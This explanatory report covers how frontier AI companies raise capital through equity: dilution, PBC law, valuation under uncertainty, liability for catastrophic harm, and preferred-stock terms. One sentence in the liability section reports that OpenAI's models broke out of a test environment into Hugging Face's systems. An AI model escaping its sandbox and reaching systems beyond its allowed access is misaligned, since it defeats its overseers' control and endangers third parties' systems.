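# Raising Capital for Frontier AI Companies by Selling Equity: Investor Returns, Control Rights and Fraud Risk

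## What an equity sale is, and why frontier AI companies rely on it

In an equity sale, a company issues new shares and sells them to an investor. The company owes no interest on the money and never has to repay it. The investor owns part of the company and gains or loses as the company's value changes. Young companies usually raise money this way in a series of sales called funding rounds. One or more lead investors negotiate the price of a round, and others then join on much the same terms.

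A frontier AI company builds, or says it will build, AI systems at or near the highest level of capability. The best known are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; and xAI, which Elon Musk founded. Training and running these systems takes enormous amounts of computing power ("compute"), and companies must pay for much of it before anyone knows what a system will earn. They have raised a large part of the money for compute by selling equity.

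### Two bundles of rights in one share

A share gives its owner two kinds of rights. Cash-flow rights entitle the owner to part of the profits, part of the price if someone buys the whole company, and any rise in the share's value. Control rights are powers to elect directors and to vote on or block major decisions. In the simplest company, every share has one vote and an equal part of the profits, so a person who owns 30% of the shares gets 30% of the profits and 30% of the votes.

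Company law lets a company separate the financial rights attached to its shares from the control rights. It can sell shares that carry no vote, give its founders shares with ten votes each, or promise one investor a veto over mergers that the investor's percentage alone would never justify. Investors in private companies mostly buy preferred stock, which carries extra contractual rights such as these vetoes. The most common extra right is a liquidation preference, which entitles the holder to a set amount before ordinary shareholders receive anything when the company is sold or wound up.

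OpenAI shows how much a shareholder's control can differ from its financial stake. OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) valued the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation's stake in the business at over $180 billion after the investments of February 2026, a little over a fifth of the company's $840 billion value including the new money. Yet the nonprofit's board kept control of the for-profit business under an October 2025 agreement with regulators, as Fortune (2026) reported. The other shareholders together own nearly four fifths of the shares, but their say in decisions is much smaller than their financial stake.

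Some investors want both. OpenAI (2024), in a March post about its dealings with Musk, recounted that in late 2017 he asked for majority equity, initial control of the board and the post of chief executive. The talks failed, on this account, because the others thought it against OpenAI's mission for any individual to have absolute control. (OpenAI published the post while Musk was suing it, so it is one litigant's selection of the emails.)

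### The arithmetic of a round

Suppose a laboratory has 90 million shares and agrees with an investor on a price of $100 each. The existing shares are then worth $9 billion, which is the pre-money valuation. The investor pays $1 billion for 10 million new shares. The laboratory now has 100 million shares, worth $10 billion at the same price. This is the post-money valuation, which equals the pre-money valuation plus the $1 billion in new cash. The investor owns 10% of the shares.

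In general, an investor who puts in an amount *I* at a pre-money valuation *P* ends up with

*I* / (*P* + *I*)

of the company. People often quote a valuation without its label, and the label matters: $1 billion at a $9 billion *post-money* valuation would buy 11.1%.

A year later the laboratory needs more. It issues enough new shares for the newcomers to own 25% of the enlarged company, which takes 33.3 million shares on top of the existing 100 million. The first investor still has 10 million, but now out of 133.3 million, and so owns 7.5%. This fall is dilution, and the rule for it is to multiply the old stake by whatever fraction the newcomers leave: 10% × (1 − 0.25) = 7.5%. (If the company instead issued new shares equal to 25% of the *old* count, the first investor would keep 8%. It pays to ask which base a percentage refers to.)

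Whether dilution hurts an investor financially depends on the price of the new shares. If the newcomers pay $300 a share, they put in $10 billion, the company is worth $40 billion, and the first investor's 7.5% is worth $3 billion, three times what the investor paid. If they pay $60 a share, they put in $2 billion, the company is worth $8 billion, and the same 7.5% is worth $600 million. With one vote per share, the first investor's voting power drops by a quarter in both cases, and a high price doesn't compensate someone who bought the shares for the votes.

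OpenAI's early 2026 round follows the same arithmetic. The company announced $110 billion at a pre-money valuation of $730 billion and left the round open to other investors. By March the total had reached $122 billion, and OpenAI valued itself at $852 billion, which is $730 billion plus $122 billion. The new shares made up 14.3% of the company, so the round reduced every earlier holder's percentage by about a seventh.

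### The alternatives to equity

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory, initially funded by donations. Its founders announced that they and other backers had committed $1 billion. Two of the founders, Greg Brockman and Sam Altman, had originally planned to raise $100 million. According to OpenAI's March 2024 post, Elon Musk pressed for a much bigger number "to avoid sounding hopeless" and wrote that he would cover whatever others did not provide.

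OpenAI received far less than the announced $1 billion. In a December post arguing for a change of structure, OpenAI (2024) counted $137 million in cash donations, less than a third of it from Musk. That agrees with the March post, which reported less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors. Outside counts are close. TechStory's *Elon Musk’s OpenAI Funding Controversy* found $133.2 million in tax filings through 2021, and OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) put Musk's part at $38 million. So between 13% and 14% of the announced amount arrived as cash. Cloud companies also gave credits and discounts on computing, which the December post valued at $1.8 million from Amazon and at least $50 million each from Microsoft's Azure and Google Cloud. Counting Azure and Google Cloud at $50 million each brings the total to roughly $240 million.

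The record only partly supports the view that OpenAI's donors broke their word. OpenAI said in its launch announcement that it expected to spend only a tiny fraction of the billion dollars in the next few years, and the cash it received was more than Brockman and Altman had first set out to raise. The donation model failed because of the estimated cost of the project. In early 2017 OpenAI's leaders worked out how much compute they might need to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the company defines as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work, and concluded that they would need billions of dollars per year. By 2019 they estimated that the whole project would cost on the order of $10 billion, and all the cash donations together made up about 1.4% of that.

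Donors also had power over the laboratory, even though they owned no shares. When Musk withheld funding during the quarrel of late 2017, another backer, Reid Hoffman, covered salaries and operations. A laboratory that depends on donations has to keep its largest donor satisfied month by month, with no contract that guarantees further funding.

OpenAI set up a for-profit arm in 2019, controlled by the nonprofit and with a cap on what investors could earn. That arm raised a little over $100 million, and then $1 billion from Microsoft. Microsoft's investment alone was more than seven times all the cash donations to the nonprofit. Giving to the nonprofit then almost stopped. According to Fortune's reading of the tax filings, it received $4,433 in contributions in 2024. That figure is weak evidence of how much donors might have given if OpenAI had stayed a charity, since few people donate to an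 organization that has found investors.

A company can fund itself from revenue without giving up ownership, but revenue comes late. OpenAI had no product until 2020, and it says it built its first one partly because investors wanted evidence that the technology could earn money before AGI. Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*, relayed reports that OpenAI had about $50 billion in annualized revenue at the end of September 2026 and more than $665 billion in commitments for chips and data centers. At that level of revenue, paying off the commitments would take about thirteen years even if all the revenue went toward them. The comparison is rough, because such commitments stretch over many years and OpenAI's revenue had grown 77% over the previous year. But that growth depends on computing capacity, which OpenAI has to secure first.

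Debt leaves a company's ownership unchanged as long as the company makes its payments. A lender earns no more than the agreed interest, so lenders focus on what happens if things go badly. They will lend against data centers and chips, which they can seize and resell, but a half-finished research program is worth much less to them. Suppose the laboratory with the $10 billion post-money valuation has a one-in-five chance of becoming worth $50 billion and will otherwise be worth nothing. Leaving aside later dilution and the cost of waiting, an investor who pays $1 billion for 10% has a one-in-five chance of holding $5 billion, so the stake's expected value equals its price. A lender of the same $1 billion would have to be repaid $5 billion in the good case to break even, which is 400% interest. Such a loan is in effect an equity stake that must be repaid by a fixed date, which may arrive before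 anyone knows how the research has turned out.

Debt can also end in dilution, at a time and price the borrower does not choose. Gibson Dunn's *Delaware Court of Chancery Holds That Statutory Safe Harbor Protects PBC Directors* (2026) describes the case of MPower Financing, a company that lends to international students. MPower's loan agreements required it to hold at least $17 million in cash on January 31, 2025, and an attempt to sell equity had failed. One day before the deadline, two of its existing lenders offered $20 million in exchange for an option to convert about $109 million of their loans into shares. Using the option in full would raise their holding from about 25% of the company to about 85%. The final price was $2.25 a share, compared with $15.50 in a 2021 funding round. A convertible note, which is a loan that turns into shares on terms agreed at the outset, at least sets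 the conversion rate while the company still has some bargaining power.

A laboratory can also sell itself to a larger company that will fund it. Musk proposed this for OpenAI in early 2018, when he forwarded an email suggesting that it "attach to Tesla as its cash cow" and called the idea exactly right. OpenAI's leaders turned the proposal down. Such a sale funds the laboratory for as long as the parent is able and willing to pay, but it also gives the parent both bundles of rights at once. The people who built the laboratory keep only the influence that the parent allows them.

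That leaves equity, which suits a business with high costs now and a small chance of an enormous payoff later. Investors can spread their money over many companies and tolerate most of them failing. The laboratory pays them only if it succeeds, but it permanently gives up a share of its future value, and each new funding round reopens the argument over who controls the company.

### Legal forms

A company's legal form affects what an investor can buy and what a director must do after the sale. Frontier AI companies have had four forms to choose from. Most of the relevant law comes from Delaware, where most large American companies incorporate and the Court of Chancery hears their disputes.

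A nonprofit has no owners, so it has no equity to sell. Its directors owe their duty to its charitable purpose. OpenAI's articles of incorporation committed it to making sure that AGI benefits all of humanity and ruled out "the private gain of any person". Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* based its case against loosening the nonprofit's control on that phrase. Because a nonprofit has no shareholders to complain, state attorneys general are mainly responsible for enforcing its directors' duty. For that reason, the AI experts and legal scholars whose critical letter Lawfare described took their objections to the attorneys general of two states.

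Donors have a harder time in court. Musk sued OpenAI for breach of a charitable trust. He sought $150 billion in damages, payable to a charitable trust, and an end to the for-profit structure, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026). In May 2026 an advisory jury took two hours to find that he had waited too long to sue, and the judge accepted the finding. Because the case was decided on the deadline, it did not settle whether a donor who sued in time could have won.

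A limited liability company (LLC) is mostly a contract among its members. Under Delaware's LLC statute, managers owe duties of care and loyalty to the company and its members by default, but the members' agreement can narrow or abolish those duties, apart from a minimum obligation to deal in good faith. Members can sue on the contract or on the company's behalf. The freedom to set their own terms appeals to laboratories that want to put a mission above profit in writing, and OpenAI used a close relative of the LLC, a limited partnership, for its capped-profit arm in 2019. But each investor has to study a custom-made agreement. By December 2024, OpenAI was saying publicly that investors at the scale it now needed wanted "conventional equity and less structural bespokeness".

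In an ordinary corporation, the directors must try to increase the company's long-term value for the benefit of the stockholders. *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties* (Greco and Guarnera, 2026) explains that they may consider workers, customers or the public only as a means to that end. When control of the company is up for sale, the *Revlon* ruling of 1986 narrows this duty to pursuing the highest value reasonably available. Even a stockholder with a very small holding can sue the directors, either directly or on behalf of the company.

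OpenAI and Anthropic now use the public benefit corporation (PBC) form. A PBC is a for-profit company with ordinary shares, but its charter must name at least one specific public benefit. Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* requires the board to balance stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of the people the company's conduct materially affects, and the public benefit named in the charter. The statute does not set how much weight each one gets.

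The directors owe no duty to the people who are supposed to benefit, so a member of the public who thinks an AI company has neglected its stated purpose has no claim under this law. Only stockholders can sue to enforce the balancing duty, and they must own at least 2% of the outstanding shares, individually or together. For a company listed on a national stock exchange, the threshold is 2% or $2 million worth of shares, whichever is less.

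At a 2026 valuation of $965 billion, two percent of a private company is $19.3 billion of stock, which few holders have. Once the company lists its shares, $2 million of stock is enough to bring a lawsuit, a threshold nearly ten thousand times lower. Stockholders of a PBC also receive a report on its public benefit at least every two years. The Fletcher School's *Does AI serve society or shareholders* describes an annual report that also goes to the public, but Delaware's statute requires the report to be annual or public only if the company's charter or bylaws do.

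MPower is a PBC, and its rescue led to the first written ruling on what PBC directors owe stockholders in a sale of control. Investors with about 30% of the shares, far above the threshold, sued the directors who had approved the lenders' offer. The Court of Chancery dismissed the case on July 29, 2026. It held that the *Revlon* duty to maximize the price cannot bind PBC directors, because it would contradict their duty to balance. It also applied a statutory protection under which a director who makes an informed and disinterested decision has met the duty to balance, unless no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve of the result. Holders of more than half of MPower's stock had demanded a vote on the deal, but the company never held one.

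Gibson Dunn's lawyers warn against reading too much into the ruling. The plaintiffs had conceded that the directors were disinterested, a higher court may disagree, and the judge left open whether courts in future cases should look more closely at how reasonably directors balance competing interests. The only lesson that seems clear to me for buyers of PBC shares is that the form gives directors more discretion and gives investors and the public few ways to influence how they use it.

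### The largest rounds

The sums raised have grown about as fast as the cost estimates. OpenAI's valuation rose from $300 billion to $730 billion in the eleven months to February 2026, according to Small's *OpenAI Just Raised Record $110 Billion* (2026). Anthropic raised $65 billion in May 2026. NHPR's *AI giant Anthropic prepares to sell stock to the public* (2026) reports that the round took Anthropic's valuation to $965 billion, above OpenAI's $852 billion.

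An announced total can be much larger than the cash received, as in 2015. Of the $50 billion that Amazon promised OpenAI in February 2026, Founded's *Backed by Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank* counts $15 billion as payable upfront. The other $35 billion depends on milestones such as a stock exchange listing or technical progress. Investors call each of these parts a tranche. When OpenAI announced the $110 billion total, nearly a third of it was therefore conditional.

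OpenAI's latest round has been harder to fill. The company sought up to $30 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, then closed a first $11 billion at $1.25 trillion on November 6, 2026, according to Reuters' *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says* (2026). Those figures came from unnamed sources, but the $1.25 trillion valuation is consistent with a later public statement by OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, that the price is almost one and a half times March's, reported in EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Ongoing Raise Carries a Valuation Nearly 50% Above March* (2026). The total reached $15 billion by November 12, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *OpenAI Raises $15 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026). The round was still open on December 2, with a target of $20 billion, according to Pritchard's *OpenAI Struggles to Close Its $20 Billion Round* (2026). Raising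 $20 billion would mean selling about 1.6% of the company, whether the $1.25 trillion valuation is pre-money or post-money.

The table lists the largest of these investments, with a dash where the company or the press reports named no figure or lead investor.

| Date | Company | Amount | Valuation | Lead or largest named investors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | OpenAI | $1 billion, after a first round of over $100 million | — | Microsoft |
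| Completed December 2025 | OpenAI | $41 billion | $300 billion (March 2025) | SoftBank |
| February 2026 | OpenAI | $110 billion announced | $730 billion pre-money | Amazon, NVIDIA, SoftBank |
| March 2026 | OpenAI | $122 billion, including February's $110 billion | $852 billion post-money | Amazon, NVIDIA, SoftBank |
| May 2026 | Anthropic | $65 billion | $965 billion post-money | — |
| November 2026, still open | OpenAI | $15 billion of a planned $20 billion | $1.25 trillion | SoftBank, MGX |

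## Pricing a company whose success is uncertain

Investors pricing an established company can start from its profits. A frontier laboratory may have no profits or even no product, so investors estimate how much it would be worth if it succeeded and how likely it is to succeed, then use those estimates to price its shares today.

### A small chance of a very large payoff

Suppose an investor pays $1 billion for 10% of a laboratory that will end up worth either $1 trillion or nothing. Dilution will have reduced the stake by then: four later rounds that each sell 20% of the enlarged company leave 10% × 0.8⁴, or about 4%. Success therefore pays the investor $40 billion, and the expected value of the stake is

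chance of success × final stake × value on success.

With a 5% chance of success, that comes to $2 billion, twice what the investor paid. With a 1% chance it is $0.4 billion, an average loss of $600 million. The break-even chance is 2.5%. (An investor who forgot about dilution would put it at 1%.)

Nobody can reliably tell a 1% chance of success from a 5% chance for an unbuilt technology, yet that difference decides whether the deal is excellent or terrible. The annual return also depends on how long the investor waits. If a stake's expected value doubles over ten years, the expected return is 7.2% a year, which is little compensation for a 95% chance of losing everything. An investor who wants 20% a year and expects to wait eight years needs an expected value of $4.3 billion, which requires a nearly 11% chance of success. The assumed trillion-dollar value has become easier to defend since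 OpenAI's valuation passed that mark.

Venture funds, which pool other people's money to buy stakes in young companies, cope with such odds by making many bets. A fund might split its money equally among 20 laboratories, each with a 5% chance of paying back 40 times the stake. On average one succeeds, which doubles the fund's money even though the other 19 fail. The chance that all 20 fail and the fund loses everything is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. With 100 such investments, the chance of ending with a loss falls to about 12%. Turning down a winner costs the fund far more than backing another failure, because a failure loses only the money invested in it.

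All this assumes that the laboratories succeed or fail independently. If a collapse in demand for AI would make them all fail, owning shares in twenty gives little protection.

### Risk that falls on outsiders

Suppose a laboratory has to choose between two projects. The safe one is worth $20 billion. The ambitious one has a 5% chance of making the company worth $1 trillion and a 2% chance of causing $5 trillion in damage to people outside the company. Shareholders who pay for none of the damage compare $50 billion (5% of $1 trillion) with $20 billion and choose the ambitious project. For society as a whole, subtracting the expected damage of $100 billion (2% of $5 trillion) makes the ambitious project worth minus $50 billion, compared with $20 billion for the safe one.

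The example leaves out any benefit to outsiders. If success also brought the public more than $1.4 trillion in benefits that the company could not charge for, the ambitious project would be better for society too. Shareholders would make the same choice either way, because they count neither the harm nor the benefit to outsiders.

The argument goes back to Jensen and Meckling (1976), who used it in *Agency costs and the theory of the firm* to explain why nobody runs a large company on $10,000 of personal money and $100 million of loans. They argued that such an owner would favor projects with very high payoffs even if success were very unlikely, because the owner would keep most of the gains and the lenders would bear most of the losses.

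A small example shows the mechanism. A company owes its lenders $100 million. A safe plan will bring in $110 million for certain, and a gamble will bring in either $200 million or nothing, with even odds. Under the safe plan the lenders get their $100 million and the owners get $10 million. Under the gamble the owners have an even chance of $100 million, worth $50 million on average, and the lenders' claim is worth only $50 million. The gamble destroys $10 million of value and shifts $50 million from lenders to owners, who end up $40 million better off. In Jensen and Meckling's notation, with 1 for the safe plan and 2 for the gamble,

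*S*₂ − *S*₁ = (*B*₁ − *B*₂) − (*V*₁ − *V*₂),

where *S* is the value of the shares, *B* the value of the debt and *V* the value of the whole company. The owners gain whenever the lenders' loss is larger than the company's loss.

Jensen and Meckling concluded that lenders who see the owner's temptation to take risks at their expense pay less for the debt and write restrictions into the loan. The owner therefore bears the cost from the start and has a reason to accept limits. Members of the public who would suffer from an AI disaster lack this protection. They have no contract with the laboratory, so they cannot charge more for the risk or forbid the project.

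Limited liability, the rule that shareholders can lose no more than they invested, makes the problem possible. Simkovic writes in *Limited Liability and the Known Unknown* that the rule may help companies raise capital, but that many people believe it also encourages excessive risk. Pistor (2020) goes further and argues that investors win whatever the outcome. That overstates the case for a laboratory, whose investors could lose their whole stake in a disaster, though they would not have to pay for damage beyond that amount.

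Courts could make the company pay for damage it causes, but only up to what it owns. Suppose the damage in the example can happen only if the ambitious project works, and the courts then take all of the company's assets. The shareholders' chance of keeping their trillion dollars falls from 5% to 3%. Their expected value falls from $50 billion to $30 billion, which is still more than the safe project is worth. If the damage comes from a project that has failed, the courts have nothing to seize, and the shareholders' expected value stays at $50 billion.

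A company can lose no more than it is worth, even if it causes far more damage than that. Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, calls this AI's judgment-proof problem and illustrates the possible scale of damage with one estimate that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion. Baker (2026), in *AI Safety Is Underfunded by Design*, quotes the policy analyst Dean Ball, who imagines someone using an $800 billion company's model in a cyberattack that does $5 trillion in damage. Ball concludes that companies have little incentive to prevent such a catastrophe, and Baker replies that they do have one. Both have a point, because the company has $800 billion to lose but would lose no more from $5 trillion of damage than from $800 billion.

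Friedman proposes that the other frontier companies cover whatever the responsible one cannot pay, each in proportion to its own riskiness. A formula would estimate riskiness from inputs such as compute, model size and AI revenue. The responsible company's shareholders would face the same calculation as before, since they could still lose only their stake, but rivals would have a reason to watch each other and share safety tools. The money might still fall short. OpenAI and Anthropic together are worth about $2.2 trillion at their latest private valuations, less than half of the $5 trillion in the example, and a catastrophe would probably lower both valuations. Friedman concedes that the scheme would have little effect if courts rarely find companies liable.

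Another proposal, from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), would act earlier by having courts award punitive damages for near misses, meaning smaller accidents of the same kind that a company can still afford to pay for. Shareholders would take these damages into account because the company would have to pay them while it still has money. The proposal fails if a disaster comes without smaller accidents first.

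A laboratory that causes harm may damage its reputation and lose customers, staff and future investors, even when nobody can prove fault in court. For small, repeated harms, this threat can restrain a company more than the law does. For a catastrophe, it is limited in the same way as liability, because a company cannot lose more than its whole value. Competition weakens the restraint further. Friedman argues that a company that moves resources from capabilities to safety risks falling behind rivals that don't.

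In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to *英伟达给 GPT 之父Ilya Sutskever花了50亿美元* (余, 2026). Four months later, investors paid almost one and a half times the March price for OpenAI's shares. This is weak evidence about how investors would react to a worse incident, because OpenAI's revenue was growing fast and nobody knows what the price would have been without the break-in.

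An index fund that owns 1% of the laboratory and 1% of every other company would bear some of the damage through its other holdings. In the example, such a fund does better with the safe project if more than 30% of the damage falls on the companies it owns. The share could be lower, because deaths, illness and lost wages reduce share prices only indirectly. For a fund that owns 10% of the laboratory and 0.1% of every other company, the ambitious project is worth $5 billion, against an expected loss of at most $100 million on its other holdings. The largest named investors in OpenAI's rounds, including SoftBank, Amazon and NVIDIA, are closer to this second kind of owner.

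### Buying information in stages

Investors can improve poor odds by paying in stages and stopping if early results are bad. The laboratory in the earlier example has a 1% chance of success, and $1 billion buys a final stake worth $40 billion if it succeeds. An investor who pays the whole sum at once loses $600 million on average. The investor could instead pay $100 million for a first experiment and keep the right to invest the other $900 million on the same terms. The experiment gives a good result 90% of the time if the laboratory is on the right track and 10% of the time if it is not.

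| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a good result | (1% × 90%) + (99% × 10%) | 10.8% |
| Chance of success after a good result | 0.9% ÷ 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Value of the stake after a good result | 8.3% × $40 billion | $3.3 billion |
| Average gain from the whole plan | 10.8% × ($3.33 billion − $0.9 billion) − $0.1 billion | $163 million |

The laboratory's prospects are the same as before. The investor gains by not spending $900 million in the 89.2% of cases where the experiment's results are disappointing.

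The contract determines who collects that gain. If it fixed the later price in advance, as in a deal paid in tranches, the investor does. If each stage is a new round at a new price, the gain goes to the founders and earlier shareholders. If a laboratory waits for a good result and its post-money valuation rises from $10 billion to $40 billion, it can raise $1 billion by selling 2.5% of the company instead of 10%. Founders who expect good results therefore have a reason to raise little at first.

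The plan works only if the experiment is hard to fake. Suppose the laboratory can manipulate a demonstration so that a hopeless project passes half the time instead of 10% of the time. A pass then raises the chance of success only from 1% to 1.8%. The stake is worth $0.7 billion, less than the $0.9 billion still to pay, so an investor should refuse to continue even after a pass, and one who doesn't understand this will overpay.

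Staged funding also puts the laboratory on a schedule. Gornall and Strebulaev (2017) report in *Squaring Venture Capital Valuations with Reality* that venture-backed companies typically create a new class of shares every 12 to 24 months as they raise money. A laboratory on that schedule has about a year of work to show investors before it starts raising money again. Its managers have reason to pick experiments that will finish in time and produce a number that outsiders recognize, such as a benchmark score. Research that takes three years suffers, and so does safety testing, where the best result is often finding no problem. The pressure is greatest when the cash is nearly gone. Shareholders then have little left to lose, so a long shot is better for them than a modest result, much as it is for Jensen and Meckling's indebted owner.

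Jensen and Meckling's work also suggests a partial remedy. Suspicious investors pay less for shares, so the owner gains by agreeing in advance to supply regular reports, if the company can produce them more cheaply than outsiders could. A laboratory may also get a better price by letting investors run their own tests, provided a weak laboratory would fail those tests.

### Why headline valuations mislead

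After a funding round, the press usually reports the post-money valuation, which is the total number of shares multiplied by the price of the newest ones. This method is sound for a company with one kind of share, but private companies have several, with an average of eight among those Gornall and Strebulaev examined. The newest shares usually carry the best protection, such as a liquidation preference or a guaranteed return if the company lists on a stock exchange. The calculation treats the older shares as if they had the same protection.

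Gornall and Strebulaev (2020), in *Squaring venture capital valuations with reality*, the published version of the study, measured the error for 135 American "unicorns", private companies with reported valuations above $1 billion. They read each company's certificate of incorporation, the legal filing that sets out what every class of share receives. From it they worked out *f*(*X*), the amount the newest investors would collect if the company ended up worth *X*. They modeled *X* as a value that grows along a random path, with an annual volatility of 90%, until the company is sold, closed or listed at an unknown time *T*. Then they solved

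*I* = E[*e*^(−*rT*) *f*(*X*(*T*))]

for the company's value today. *I* is the amount the newest investors paid, *r* is the risk-free interest rate and E stands for an average over the possible futures, weighted by the probabilities that finance theory uses for pricing options. The solution is the value at which the new shares are worth exactly their price.

In the working paper's simplest case, a company raises $100 million at a $1 billion post-money valuation by selling ordinary preferred shares. The company's fair value is $771 million, so the post-money valuation is 30% too high. If the new investors are also guaranteed their money back in an IPO, the valuation is 56% too high.

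Reported valuations of the 135 companies averaged 48% above fair value. At that average, a company reported at $10 billion would be worth about $6.8 billion. Fourteen companies were reported at more than twice their fair value. Reported valuations overstated common shares, which founders and employees usually hold, even more, by 56%. Nearly half of the companies, 65 of them, were worth less than $1 billion.

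The payments company Square illustrates the effect of these terms. In October 2014 it sold shares at $15.46 each, which gave it a headline valuation of $6 billion across 388 million total shares. Gornall and Strebulaev estimated its fair value at $2.2 billion. Thirteen months later Square listed at $9 a share, which valued it at $2.66 billion before the new money. The 2014 investors, who had been guaranteed at least $18.56 a share, received $93 million of extra stock.

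A company's headline valuation can rise even as the company loses value. In August 2008, after several failed launches and during the financial crisis, SpaceX raised money by promising the new investors twice their money back. Its headline valuation rose 36% from the previous round, while its fair value, estimated with the same model, fell 67%.

The size of the excess depends on assumptions about volatility, debt and how companies end. When Gornall and Strebulaev varied these one at a time in the working paper, the median excess ranged from 23% to 48%, compared with 37% in their main estimate. A larger limitation is that the method assumes the newest investors paid the right price. It adjusts for the terms of the shares, but it cannot detect when everyone in a round was too optimistic.

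The sample predates the current AI laboratories, and how much the headline valuation overstates a company's value varies with the contract. At Uber the excess was 12%, because the newest investors had few extra rights. Under the same terms, small rounds inflate the headline valuation more than large ones. In the simple case, raising $10 million at a $1 billion valuation gives an excess of 44%, and raising $400 million gives 14%. OpenAI's latest round is small relative to its valuation, so any strong protection attached to the new shares would inflate the headline considerably. An employee weighing a job offer, or a buyer of common shares, should check the certificate of incorporation before relying on the headline valuation.

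### Laboratories without products

OpenAI's investors can at least set its price against its revenue. Some newer laboratories have raised billions with nothing to sell.

Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded Safe Superintelligence in June 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. The company intends to build a safe superintelligence without releasing any products first. According to *Ilya获黄仁勋重金押注* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 智东西, it raised $1 billion at a $5 billion valuation in September 2024 and a reported $2 billion more in March 2025, and was valued at about $30 billion that year. 余 puts that valuation at about $32 billion. The data firm PitchBook counted $7 billion raised by July 2026, more than twice the total of those two rounds. The company still had no revenue, and 33 people listed it as their employer on LinkedIn.

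In July 2026 the chip maker NVIDIA took a stake in Safe Superintelligence (SSI) that *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026) describes as substantial. SSI said the money would let it increase its compute tenfold within 12 months. Neither company published the amount, which press reports put at $5 billion. SSI's $32 billion valuation predates the deal and may be well out of date.

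The evidence behind these prices has changed over time. Early investors had Sutskever's record, including his work on OpenAI's GPT models and on AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition system that started the current era of AI. NVIDIA decided to invest after what it called rare access to the company's secret research. That access is better evidence than a reputation, but outsiders cannot assess what NVIDIA saw. NVIDIA also gained a customer that had relied mainly on Google's chips. In late August, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported that a first product might be close.

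Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, founded Thinking Machines Lab and raised $2 billion for it in 2025 at a valuation above $10 billion. In July 2026 the lab released its first model, Inkling, which anyone can download and adapt. According to Constantin (2026), in *Thinking Machines Inkling*, the lab admitted that Inkling was not the best model available.

By then investors had a product to judge, and Thinking Machines Lab's asking price still rose. The Information's *Thinking Machines Lab In Talks to Raise Billions* put the pre-money valuation under discussion at $40 billion or more. In September the laboratory planned to raise $5 billion to $6 billion, about half of it from NVIDIA, according to Dina (2026) in *Nvidia would fund half of Thinking Machines Lab's raise*. It opened a $5 billion round at a $40 billion valuation on November 5, after talks at $50 billion had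 collapsed, according to DoNews' *Thinking Machines Lab以400亿美元估值融资50亿美元*, a machine-written news item. The Russian business site rb.ru gives the same terms in Стаценко's *Стартап бывшего техдиректора OpenAI Миры Мурати готовится привлечь $5 млрд*, which adds that a third of the team has left, some of them for Meta. Investors first paid for the laboratory's people, so these departures took away part of what they had bought.

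Flapping Airplanes, which started in late 2025, is trying to train AI with much less data and compute. In October 2026 it raised $1 billion at a $6 billion valuation from investors led by Index and Lux. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI lab Flapping Airplanes is now worth $6B* that this is four times its value in January. Rojas (2026) describes in *A San Francisco AI lab with a couple dozen staff* a lab with the same figures that has no product or customers. Investors are betting on a research idea that, if it works, would let the lab use far less of the compute that makes its rivals so expensive. That could also mean less dilution for early shareholders.

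The table uses the formula from the start of this section to show how likely an investor must think success is to justify paying each price. It assumes that later rounds leave the investor with 40% of the original stake, as in the worked case, and that success means a company worth $1 trillion. It ignores the cost of waiting and any special terms on the shares.

| Laboratory | Latest reported valuation | Product | Break-even chance of success |
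|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Superintelligence | about $32 billion, before NVIDIA's investment | None reported by August 2026 | 8% |
| Thinking Machines Lab | $45 billion post-money, if the $5 billion round closes | Downloadable models since July 2026 | 11% |
| Flapping Airplanes | $6 billion | None | 1.5% |

On the same assumptions, a chance of success of only 1.25% would have justified the price of Safe Superintelligence's first round in 2024. Investors who paid the later price had to believe that success had become more than six times as likely or would be worth more than six times as much. The company had published no results that outsiders could use to check either belief.

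## Setting what investors can earn

An investor's return depends on the price of the round, which sets how many shares they get, and on the contract attached to the shares, which sets how much each share pays out. Two investors who paid the same price can therefore end up with very different returns.

### Ordinary and preferred shares

Each ordinary share, also called common stock, receives an equal part of whatever remains after a company has paid its debts and any prior claims. Two classes can have different voting rights and still earn the same. In Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing for its stock exchange listing, Class A shares have one vote each and Class N shares have none, but both have the same financial rights.

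The liquidation preference on preferred stock is usually "one times", meaning it equals the price the investor paid. If the preference is *non-participating*, the investor must choose between taking that sum and converting to ordinary shares. If it is *participating*, the investor takes the sum and then shares in the remaining proceeds.

Suppose an investor pays $2 billion for 20% of a laboratory, at a post-money valuation of $10 billion. The table shows what the investor collects when another company buys the laboratory, assuming the laboratory has no debts and no other preferred stock.

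| Sale price | Ordinary shares | One-times non-participating | One-times participating |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $0.2 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| $4 billion | $0.8 billion | $2 billion | $2.4 billion |
| $10 billion | $2 billion | $2 billion | $3.6 billion |
| $50 billion | $10 billion | $10 billion | $11.6 billion |

With the non-participating preference, the investor takes $2 billion if the company is sold for $4 billion, because 20% of the price would be only $0.8 billion. At $50 billion, the investor converts and takes $10 billion. Both choices pay the same at a sale price of $10 billion, and above that the investor does better by converting. This switching price is the preference divided by the percentage stake, so for a one-times preference it equals the post-money valuation. With a two-times preference, the switching price would be $20 billion, and the investor would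 take all the proceeds of the $4 billion sale.

The non-participating preference protects investors in a bad outcome and costs the other shareholders nothing in a good one. The participating version pays investors $1.6 billion more than ordinary shares would at every sale price from $2 billion up. This makes it more like a price cut than insurance, which is why founders usually resist it.

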